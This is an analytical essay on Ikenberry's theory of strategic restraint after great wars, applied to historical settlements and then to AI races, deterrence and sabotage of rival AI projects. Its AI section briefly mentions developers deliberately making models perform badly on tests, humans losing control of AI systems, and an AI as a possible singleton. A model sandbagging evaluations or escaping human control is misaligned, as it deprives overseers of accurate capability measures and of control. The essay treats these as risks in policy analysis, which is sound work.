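Ikenberry studies the settlements after great wars, when one state suddenly has far more power than the rest and the old rules have collapsed. The winner can dominate the other states, using its strength to win each dispute over who gets what. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it won't later dominate or abandon them.

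### Why a winner might accept limits

A winner that dominates other states has to keep watching and threatening governments that resent the arrangement. If those governments accept the rules as legitimate, the winner can spend less on enforcement. The winner will also probably decline, and rules it writes while strong may keep favoring it after other states catch up.

An invented example illustrates Ikenberry's argument, for which he gives no figures. Suppose the winner and everyone else divide 100 units of benefit a year. A winner that dominates takes 80 and spends 15 on garrisons and threats, so it keeps 65. Twenty years later the others have recovered, and it can take only 50 while still spending 15, so it keeps 35. A winner that binds itself takes 60 from the start and spends 5, so it keeps 55 in both periods, provided the institutions last. Over two periods of equal length, the winner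 that binds itself keeps an average of 55 units a year, compared with 50 for the winner that dominates.

The result reverses if the winner never expects to decline, since 65 a year forever is better than 55. A state that expected AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage would therefore lose one of Ikenberry's two reasons for restraint. It might lose the other if AI made enforcement take few resources.

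The weaker states want a limit on what they can lose. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, under which a party that loses an election accepts the result because the winner can't ruin it and it may win next time. Weak states that expect the winner to decline could wait to sign and get better terms later, but Ikenberry argues that a very strong winner frightens them into wanting limits now and also has more to offer in return.

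In a later book, *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry describes restraint as a kind of currency, which a state can exchange for what it wants from others. Chad could offer to limit its own freedom of action, but few governments would give anything in return, because Chad can't do them much harm. They would give much more for the same offer from a state that could dominate them, so long as that state can really restrain itself. A leading state will make the offer only where it cares about what the others do. Ikenberry argues that the United States wanted more from the Europeans than from its Asian allies, so it accepted more limits on itself in Europe by joining a multilateral alliance, but made separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and others in Asia.

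The argument is weakest in requiring that the leader can restrain itself. The wider the gap in power, the more the weaker states want a promise of restraint and the less they can do if the leader breaks it. Powell's analysis of bargaining supports this, since a state can credibly promise only what it couldn't take back by force.

Ikenberry relies on democracy to close this gap. When the leading state is a democracy, it debates its policies in public, so foreigners can usually see a change coming. They also have what he calls "voice opportunities", or chances to lobby its legislature, ministries and newspapers. Once a democracy has passed a treaty into law and built agencies and alliances around it, many people have to agree before it can withdraw, while an autocrat may be able to withdraw on his own.

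This argument has some merit, but democratic governments also change every few years, and a legislature that can block withdrawal from a treaty can also refuse to ratify one. Other promises, like the Iran agreement, never become treaties, so a single president can end them. Ikenberry also considers only modern states that were not predators, as Alex Roland notes in his 2003 review of the book in *American Diplomacy*, and the theory doesn't explain how to get restraint from a leading state that doesn't want it.

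### The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945

Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars with the strongest navy, and its money had kept its allies fighting. It gave back many of the colonies it had captured, including Java to the Dutch, but kept the Cape of Good Hope, Malta and Mauritius. The allies were also fairly gentle with France. They left it roughly its 1790 borders, though they charged it 700 million francs and occupied part of the country. In 1818 they withdrew their troops early and admitted France to the regular meetings the four victors had promised to hold.

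Other governments could hold Britain to its colonial concessions, because it would have needed an expedition to retake Java, but they had no similar way to constrain its navy. At the peace conference in Vienna, Britain had refused even to discuss its rights at sea. A proposal for a general guarantee, under which the powers would protect one another's territory, also failed. Ikenberry blames this mainly on the fact that monarchies had no good way to bind themselves. The clearest example was Tsar Alexander I of Russia, whose foreign policy was personal and eccentric.

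But Britain, the victor with the most powerful parliament of the four, was also the one that backed away. In 1820 its foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, refused to join the others in suppressing revolutions, partly because Parliament would not have accepted it. The great powers nonetheless avoided war with one another until the 1850s. The meetings probably helped, though exhaustion and fear of revolution did too.

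In 1919 the American president, Woodrow Wilson, offered to bind the United States much more tightly. Under the Covenant of the League of Nations, members promised to protect one another against aggression. France wanted a firmer guarantee and asked for the Rhineland to be separated from Germany. Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, persuaded France to drop this demand by promising to come to its aid if Germany attacked. They signed treaties making this promise on 28 June, the same day as the Treaty of Versailles.

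The United States Senate never voted on the promise to France. The British promise depended on the American one, so it lapsed too. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the League's covenant. The last vote, in March 1920, was 49 to 35 in favor, seven votes short of the necessary two thirds. Wilson had told Democrats to reject the version with reservations, which might otherwise have passed. France had given up a territorial claim that it could have enforced with its army, and it received nothing lasting in return. In 1923 it sent troops into the Ruhr to collect reparations.

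Ikenberry thinks an agreement was achievable in 1919, and he attributes the failure to Wilson's stubborn ideas about law and his poor use of American power. That may be true of the final vote, but a rival or an ally has to deal with whatever president and Senate it gets, and the French could not have known in June that the Senate would refuse. A promise that a democracy has signed but not ratified therefore gives other states very little assurance.

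The settlement of 1945 fits the theory best. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and its alliance with Japan. It promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. It opened much of its market to their exports and gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan. It also stationed large forces in Germany, where a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers in the first days.

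The allies had little legal power to compel the United States. The North Atlantic Treaty requires each member only to take "such action as it deems necessary" if another is attacked, and any member can leave on a year's notice. The United States had a veto in the UN Security Council and the largest share of votes in the International Monetary Fund. The American soldiers in Germany were a stronger guarantee than the treaty, because no president could easily have stayed out of a war in which they had been killed.

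The allies also learned the limits of American restraint. In November 1956, after Britain and France had attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States refused to let Britain have help from the International Monetary Fund until it agreed to withdraw. Washington was coercing one of its closest allies through an institution that was supposed to restrain the United States. In August 1971 President Richard Nixon abandoned one of the main commitments of 1945 once it became expensive. American gold reserves were running down, so he stopped exchanging dollars for gold, without consulting his allies. The alliance survived both episodes.

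### The Soviet Union and the Marshall Plan

The institutions of 1945 were mostly for countries friendly to the United States. The Soviet Union took part in the Bretton Woods conference, which designed the International Monetary Fund, but decided not to join the Fund. The main American offer to include the Soviet Union came on 5 June 1947, when Secretary of State George Marshall said the United States would help pay for Europe's recovery, and did not exclude the Soviet Union, if the Europeans drew up a joint programme.

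Molotov went to Paris at the end of June with a large staff of economists, which suggests that the Soviets were at least curious. He wanted each country to list its needs and receive money separately. The British and French insisted on a common plan that would require governments to disclose their resources and accept some outside influence over their economies. Molotov walked out on 2 July. Czechoslovakia accepted an invitation to the next conference, but within days Stalin ordered it to withdraw.

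The historians Scott Parrish and Mikhail Narinsky, who studied Soviet documents in the 1990s, concluded that Stalin came to see the Marshall Plan as an attempt to pull Eastern Europe out of his control. Stalin had reason to think so. George Kennan, Marshall's chief planner, had advised making the offer so that the Soviets would either exclude themselves or have to change how they ran their economies. Congress would also have been very unlikely to pay for Soviet recovery. Like Baruch's plan of the previous year, the offer was generous, but accepting it meant opening the country to a stronger state.

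In *A Flawed Framework*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2019) argues that the postwar order is a fundamentally flawed model because it is partial and inward-looking. The Soviet Union belonged neither to NATO nor to the Western economy, so the rules by which America reassured its allies did nothing to reassure Moscow. He adds that these rules do not apply to China's security today either, because China is now the target of American alliances in Asia. China did join the World Trade Organization, but more trade did not prevent greater rivalry. He thinks ordinary alliance theory explains NATO's success well enough, since its members feared the same enemy.

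Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO in 1990 partly because Western institutions made others less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. If so, institutions that bind allies to one another can also reassure a rival outside the alliance. But the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons, and its economy was in deep trouble, so it isn't clear how much the institutions influenced its decision.

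### Can an institution hold a strong state?

Randall Schweller, another political scientist, reviewed *After Victory* in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001). He called the book a "hugely successful first step" but did not believe that institutions could bind a dominant power. His main argument, which Henry Nau quotes in an exchange of letters, *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller 2002), is that an institution serving the strong state can bind only weak states, while one independent of the strong state has no power of its own to make that state obey.

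Schweller argued instead that the allies stayed with America after the Cold War because they shared its goals and trusted it not to attack them. In his view, peace among the members kept the institutions alive, rather than the institutions keeping the peace. Glaser similarly thinks a powerful state can't effectively limit its use of force when the stakes are high. This is a bigger problem for a leader's rival than for its ally, because an ally that doubts the institutions can still rely on trust, while a rival usually has little else to rely on.

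Robert Jervis granted most of this in his letter. He agreed that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. But he thought institutions could shape what those leaders want and are able to do long before they make that decision. He gave the example of West Germany, which has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO had met its needs for security and status years earlier. He also cited research on how the British, German and American armies disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the world wars, so their leaders had little to use when the Second World War came.

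That last example is probably the most useful for a state that wants a rival to believe in its restraint. A leader that has never built a weapon can't use it on impulse, whatever it thinks of the rules. But the rival would still need to be able to verify that the weapon doesn't exist, and the leader could start building it at any time.

In his reply, Schweller proposed a test: if Jervis is right about habit and learning, states should break the rules less often over time, even as the dominant power declines. More frequent violations would mean the institutions never had much effect. The record since 2002 seems to favor Schweller, at least for the United States. For example, it has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, which stopped working in December 2019. Most other members still support the organization, so the habits may have taken hold among them but not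 in the United States.

Ikenberry first made this argument in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998) to explain why Western alliances hadn't weakened after the Soviet threat disappeared, but he has since softened it. In the preface to *Liberal Leviathan*, he distinguishes two versions. The strong version holds that the United States had tied itself into so many institutions that it could not get out, which was hard to reconcile with George W. Bush's presidency. The weak version holds that a president could try to get out but wouldn't want to, and would suffer consequences if he did. Ikenberry thinks Bush may well have suffered them, and notes that his administration retreated in its last years.

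In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), which also covers the rise of China and Donald Trump's first term, Ikenberry conceded that his early claims about continuity had been too strong. The weak version of his argument is easier to defend, but a rival that fears for its survival would find little comfort in knowing that its attacker would later regret the attack.

Ikenberry also accepts that leading states try to lock other states in while staying as free as possible themselves. Schweller says something similar, but Ikenberry expects the leader to give up some freedom to get an agreement. The events of 1956 and 1971 suggest that the United States gave up some freedom in ordinary years but took it back when the stakes were high.

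### The Washington Naval Conference

The Washington Naval Conference, held from November 1921 to February 1922, was a better test of self-binding between rivals. The United States, Britain and Japan had fought on the same side in the First World War and were now building battleships against each other. In 1916 Congress had approved a programme that, if completed, would have given the United States the world's most powerful fleet by the mid-1920s. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy.

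Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference with a proposal to cut navies instead of the speech of welcome the delegates had expected. He offered to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) totaling about 846,000 tons. Half were still under construction, and the United States had already spent more than $330 million on those. He then named the ships he wanted Britain and Japan to scrap.

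The treaty that followed stopped most new battleship construction for ten years and fixed the total size of each fleet:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

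The treaty limited new battleships to a displacement of 35,000 tons and guns of 16 inches. It would run until the end of 1936, and a country had to give two years' notice to leave.

The American concession was partly a bluff, because Congress was tired of paying for the ships and might never have finished them. But Japan couldn't count on that, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation, knew his country would lose an unlimited shipbuilding race against American industry. He also thought Japan couldn't afford a war with America, since America was the only country rich enough to lend it the money.

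Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total and got 60. Its naval planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender's. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, which was slightly too small to attack with confidence. At 60 percent, it would be 1.67 times as large. The difference came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

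American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading Japan's diplomatic cables and knew that Tokyo would accept 60 percent if pressed. Hughes pressed, but in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases across most of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan accepted a similar limit on its outlying islands. Without a strong base beyond Hawaii, the American fleet would have had great difficulty fighting near Japan, so the smaller Japanese fleet was still superior in its own waters.

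This is the clearest case so far of a leader that gave a rival real protection. Japan didn't have to trust American intentions, because a scrapped battleship takes several years to replace and a new one is hard to hide during construction. If the United States had begun fortifying Guam, Japan would have had time to respond. The signatories could manage without inspectors because ships of that size are easy to count, which is true of few things in AI.

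The agreement held for over a decade, but it caused a lasting quarrel inside Japan. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, had opposed the ratio in Washington, and other officers took up his view that it was a humiliation. In 1930 a conference in London extended the limits to cruisers and other ships. Japan got close to 70 percent overall, though less in heavy cruisers, and the navy's hard-liners accused the government of overruling them. That November an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the next year. Yardley's memoirs, published in 1931, sold well in Japan and showed readers how the Americans had bargained.

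After the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, the moderates lost most of their influence. Japan demanded naval equality, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and was free of it two years later. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. Japan was not reacting to American cheating, since the United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed and Congress did not authorize a navy of full treaty size until 1934.

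Japan's war in China and the American oil embargo had much more to do with its attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 than did the treaty it had signed nineteen years earlier, so it would be unfair to call the treaty a failure because of the attack. The return to unlimited naval building also contributed. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet, which was about 70 percent as strong as America's in late 1941, would fall to about 30 percent by 1944. The treaty had for a time suppressed this commitment problem, in which a declining state prefers to fight early.

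Japan's grievance is harder to prevent through treaty design. Japan was safer at 60 percent with no American bases nearby than it would have been in an open race, and Katō Tomosaburō understood this. But a fixed ratio put Japan's inferiority in a public document and gave his opponents something to campaign against for years. India raised a similar objection to the nonproliferation treaty in 1968.

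### America after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the United States had no equal. Ikenberry judged that its economic and military lead over its nearest rival was larger than any leading state's in three centuries. The United States had not planned for this and had to decide fairly quickly what to do.

In February 1992, Pentagon officials working under Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary for policy, drafted a Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document for planning military budgets. Its first objective was to prevent the rise of a new rival. It included allies among the possible rivals, and advised taking enough account of the advanced industrial countries' interests to discourage them from challenging American leadership. *The New York Times* published parts of the draft in March. After complaints from Congress and allied governments, the Pentagon rewrote it in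 softer language, with more about cooperation.

The draft is an unusually frank plan for keeping a lead, and it combines restraint with something close to a threat. Its objective reappeared in George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002, which said that American forces would be strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from trying to equal them. A rival that had read both documents would have had good reason to discount the friendlier language that came between them.

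NATO enlargement was a more complicated case. In February 1990 James Baker, the Secretary of State, told Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east. They were discussing Germany, and no treaty included a promise about other countries, though the treaty on German unification did bar foreign troops from the former East Germany. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the alliance in March 1999, and seven more countries followed in 2004, including three that had been part of the Soviet Union.

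For its new members, NATO's enlargement was the kind of binding Ikenberry recommends, since it committed the United States to their defence. Schweller cited the same policy, along with American military interventions in Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans, as evidence that nothing was binding the United States. Both descriptions can be true, because a promise to protect Poland necessarily looks different to Russia. NATO tried to reassure Russia. In 1997 it said it had no intention of putting nuclear weapons in the new member states and, in the security environment of the time, wouldn't permanently station substantial combat forces there. It also gave Russia a council for consultation, but no veto. Twelve days after the first three countries joined, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without the Security Council's approval and over Russia's objections.

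In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq. It had asked the Security Council for a resolution authorizing force, but gave up when it couldn't get the votes. France and Germany, two of its main allies, opposed the war, as did Russia and China. None of the institutions of 1945 stopped the invasion, as Schweller and Glaser would have predicted.

Some evidence suggests that acting without Security Council authorization made the 2003 invasion of Iraq harder and more expensive for the United States. Other governments covered about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorized. American taxpayers paid for nearly all of the much longer war that began in 2003. Turkey's parliament also refused to let American troops invade from its territory, so the army had to abandon its plan for a northern front. This supports Ikenberry's claim that legitimacy makes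 enforcement cheaper. It also supports his critics, because the invasion went ahead and Saddam Hussein's government fell within weeks.

In 2002, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth believed that other states could no longer balance against American power, but they still urged a policy of "restraint and magnanimity." In *World Out of Balance*, they recall critics asking why a state that didn't face such balancing should restrain itself. The question is reasonable, because if nobody can punish the leader, the case for restraint depends on long-term benefits that an impatient government may not care about.

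Nuno Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) explains why even a satisfied and fairly cautious leader would meet resistance. In a world with two great powers, a small state that quarrels with one can seek protection from the other, but when there is only one, it has no such protector. It can't be sure what the leader intends, or will intend after the next election, so it has a strong motive to arm itself, preferably with nuclear weapons. The leader sees the weapons programme as a threat and has a motive to attack before it succeeds, so war could break out even if neither side wants one.

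Monteiro thinks the leader can't solve the problem simply by choosing a milder policy. If it tries to change the world in its favor, it frightens more states. If it defends the status quo, it still has to confront states that reject the status quo and arm against the leader. If it withdraws from a region, the states there may fight each other. In an earlier article, he calculated that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the time the country had spent at war.

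His account of the larger powers is more hopeful. Russia and China did not have to match American forces after 1991, because their nuclear weapons made a war of conquest against them too dangerous. He adds that the United States also had to leave them room for economic growth, since a state has reason to build up its forces if economic strangulation threatens its long-term survival, even when nuclear weapons protect it from conquest.

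Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the three states Bush named an "axis of evil" in 2002, had no such protection. American inspectors found after the invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had nothing left to give up, but he couldn't prove it and was reluctant to look defenceless in front of Iran. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The United States responded with sanctions and more talks.

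## Forcing rivals to stay behind in AI

In 1992 the Pentagon's planners wanted to prevent any new rival from rising, but they had no practical way to stop a country as large as China from growing richer and arming itself. Some writers on AI expect that a state with superintelligence could use it to stop every other country from building comparable systems, and so keep its position permanently.

A state that forced its rivals to stay behind in AI would create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "singleton" in a 2006 essay. He defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that whether the leading AI project could become one depends largely on the size of its lead compared with the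 time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If that takes days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will have finished before its rivals start. If it takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition at the same time.

Bostrom noted that the United States could have tried to form a singleton during its atomic monopoly, by threatening rival programmes or by bargaining for a much stronger world government. He suspected a superintelligent system would have fewer of the doubts and internal disagreements that hold human governments back.

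### The national project

The most detailed account of a state trying to force its rivals to stay behind in AI is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by a team that opposes the strategy. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned mainly with humans losing control of AI. It assembled one of the agenda's four scenarios, a "US National Project", from essays by Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

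In this scenario the American government takes more and more control of AI development at home, perhaps by nationalising the laboratories or backing one of them. It absorbs friendly projects abroad and blocks hostile ones. It then has AI systems do the work of AI researchers, hoping to reach superintelligence quickly, and uses the result to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The project needs a lead, and its managers need to know how large it is. The lead is hard to measure because a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on tests, and nobody knows how to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. The government also has to protect its research methods and its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In 2025 the MIRI team thought that companies guarded their methods poorly, and perhaps their weights too.

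The team lists seven ways for the project to fail:

- China overtakes the United States.
- Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous systems.
- The project starts a war.
- Research runs out of computing power, or automating it yields too little.
- Humans lose control of the systems.
- Superintelligence doesn't provide a decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still works.
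- Someone uses the systems to seize power, or the government can't bring itself to use them at all.

MIRI rates the risks of war, loss of control and lasting bad government as high. It rates only the risk of misuse by terrorists as low, because a single government would closely guard the technology.

The last item on the list is that the actions needed to secure the world may be too invasive for the leader's own officials or voters, which is close to Gwern's doubt about whether governments follow through. MIRI describes the end state mostly through questions. It says the winner should stabilise the world and leave people time to think about the future, but asks how little the winner could interfere in other countries and still keep things stable. It gives only one example, AI-enabled surveillance. MIRI would prefer that the project change course and build the technology for enforcing a worldwide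 halt.

### From chip controls to ultimatums

The mildest way to hold rivals back is to deny them computing power. American export controls on chips already do this to some extent, but slowing a rival is much easier than stopping it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that to really limit training, governments would have to find nearly all the world's AI chips, gather them in data centres that inspectors can monitor, track every new chip, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. Barnett has an international agreement in mind, but a leader acting alone would need much the same information about a country that is trying to hide it.

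New chips are easier to control because a handful of factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to find, particularly if smugglers sold them or an army owns them. Better methods also keep reducing the number of chips a rival needs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 1,200 after four years at the slowest rate, and fewer than 30 after only two years at the fastest. The estimates are very uncertain, but even at the slowest rate, a leader relying on chip controls has to search for smaller sites every year.

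Chip controls do much less to hold a rival back once it has trained the model. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

The next step up is sabotage. The leader could corrupt a rival's training runs or attack the power and cooling of its data centres. It would need access to the right networks and good information about which sites matter. Sabotage mostly delays a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. Air strikes would do more damage, but the rival can copy its model weights to another site beforehand, much as Iran's uranium became impossible to account for after the strikes of 2025. China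 and Russia, unlike Iran, can also answer an air strike with nuclear weapons.

The remaining option is an ultimatum, in which the leader tells the rival to close its frontier programme or face attack. A nuclear-armed rival would believe the threat only if the leader could survive the resulting war. The rival would also have to believe that it would be safe if it complied, which the commitment problem makes harder as the leader's military power grows.

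### Would a lead of a few years defeat a nuclear deterrent?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a much shorter lead could be enough with superintelligence because he expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

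If research ran ten times as fast as before, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of progress at the old pace. But the American lead in 2026 is about six to nine months, which would equal only five to seven and a half years. For that lead to equal 20 years, research would have to run roughly 27 to 40 times as fast. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of months could be enough if AI improves rapidly enough, perhaps through hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces. The Gulf War coalition in 1991 had also spent years manufacturing its weapons and training people to use them, and Aschenbrenner responds to this point by proposing robot factories.

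Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably defeat a nuclear arsenal too. In his account, better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and swarms of mouse-sized drones could get in undetected and disable the weapons. Factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are much more doubtful about these possibilities, which they examined in *Foreign Affairs* and then in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A nuclear deterrent depends on the ability to retaliate after an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by destroying all the weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down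 whatever the victim launches.

To destroy the weapons, the attacker would have to find every submarine. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out signals that people miss. This worries Winter-Levy somewhat, because the US Navy was already fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. But Russian and Chinese submarines can use decoys and stay near home, where their navies can protect them. Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI, which is good at sorting through satellite images. Defenders don't need good AI to respond, since they can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive faster.

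An attack that is very likely to destroy each of a rival's weapons can still fail to destroy them all. If a rival has 100 separate launchers and submarines, and the leader has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the leader destroys them all only about 37 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent each, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to ruin a country. The leader also can't rehearse the attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply trust an AI system to have located all of China's weapons.

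Missile defence is also difficult, because a defender has less than half an hour to track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says that the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Aschenbrenner cites Israel as an example of good missile defence, since it intercepted nearly all of the roughly 300 weapons that Iran fired at it in April 2024. That is weak evidence, because more than half of them were slow drones and Israel is a small country with several allies nearby. A state could also get around even a perfect missile defence by smuggling in a bomb or using an underwater drone, such as the nuclear torpedo Russia is developing.

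Communications are probably the weakest point of a nuclear deterrent. AI is already useful for hacking, and Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister to open if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system to launch its missiles automatically if its leaders were dead.

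Other specialists are also sceptical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026) cites James Fearon's argument that a nuclear state's countermeasures would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence. His argument appears in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025). Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also at RAND, take the possibility of a sudden "wonder weapon" seriously, and Mitre listed it first when he told the Senate about the security problems raised by powerful AI. But they point out that breakthroughs have rarely produced such weapons, and that how well an army adopts a technology usually matters more than who invented it.

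*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), however, argues that a large enough lead in AI could change the nuclear balance. Winter-Levy and Lalwani partly agree, because nearly all the countermeasures they describe take time. Lalwani says that a very fast improvement in AI "could really change the calculus". The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI improves. The defender will probably keep up if the improvement takes years, but nobody has good evidence either way if it takes weeks.

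*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its opponents in other ways while their nuclear weapons still work. The leader might settle for subnuclear dominance, which is much easier to imagine and would probably be enough to force small countries out of AI. But Winter-Levy notes that although the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, this gives Washington only limited leverage, because the side that cares more has an advantage in a nuclear crisis. A state that regards its AI programme as necessary for survival will care a great deal about keeping it.

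Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the race is a poor bet because the winner won't rule the world if deterrence holds, and everyone is in danger if it fails. The danger may come even if the weapons never work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that merely believing an opponent can find one's missiles could undermine deterrence. A government that feared this might put its forces on hair-trigger alert or let a computer decide when to fire.

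### Sabotage from the other side

If a rival believes Aschenbrenner, it has little reason to wait for the ultimatum. He himself writes that states will have a strong incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before someone gains an irreversible lead.

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (former chief executive of the data company Scale AI) build a theory of deterrence on that incentive. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under this theory, if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and quiet interference in training runs, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Each state knows this and is therefore deterred from making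 such a bid. In their view, a runaway AI would threaten other states as much as a controlled one would, so rivals would have reason to intervene whether or not they expected the leader to keep control of its AI.

They believe that MAIM already describes the world and that governments only need to keep it stable. States should tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see some of what happens inside. A rival is quicker to act when sabotage has fewer drawbacks. In the invented example near the beginning, if quiet sabotage gives the rival a net 0.4 of the stakes instead of 0.3, it strikes once it thinks a decisive American advantage is about 22 percent likely, rather than 44 percent.

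Critics think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to act on a suspicion that researchers in another country have made software good at improving software. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in their 2025 essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that states can't reliably see when a rival has gone too far or be confident that sabotage will stop it. David Abecassis of MIRI wanted the line to be clearer and drawn earlier. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the proposal as an example of technologists' hype about AI and deterrence.

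The MIRI team points out that for MAIM to work, laboratories must be secure enough to keep out terrorists but leaky enough for foreign governments to watch and damage them. Nobody knows how to keep security at that level, and a government that thinks it is losing will try to improve its own security. Today's training runs need many thousands of chips in one place, which makes them fairly easy to see and hit, but that could change.

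Some of this criticism doesn't rule out MAIM, because deterrence doesn't require certainty. Even a fair chance of losing a hundred-billion-dollar data centre might make a government slow down. But a threat that only slows the leader doesn't reassure a rival that expects to lose everything if it guesses wrong.

In a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash think war is less likely to result than the theory suggests. Rendall and colleagues cite them to support the view that neither the United States nor China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Burdette and three colleagues also judged war unlikely in an article the same year, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

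Rendall and colleagues accept much of this. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and an attack might not work. There is also a precedent for restraint, since the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when the Soviets had no nuclear weapons. But they also note that Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think governments might take a similar risk if they could see a rival's AI improving at an explosive rate. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. The United States and China could end up at war there without either deciding to fight over AI.

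The low estimate seems right for the present. It depends, though, on leaders not believing what Aschenbrenner wants American leaders to believe.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman turn this into a general argument against racing. They accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Racing makes sense only if these assumptions are true, they argue, but if they are, China must see an American project as a threat to its existence and has reason to attack before the project is finished.

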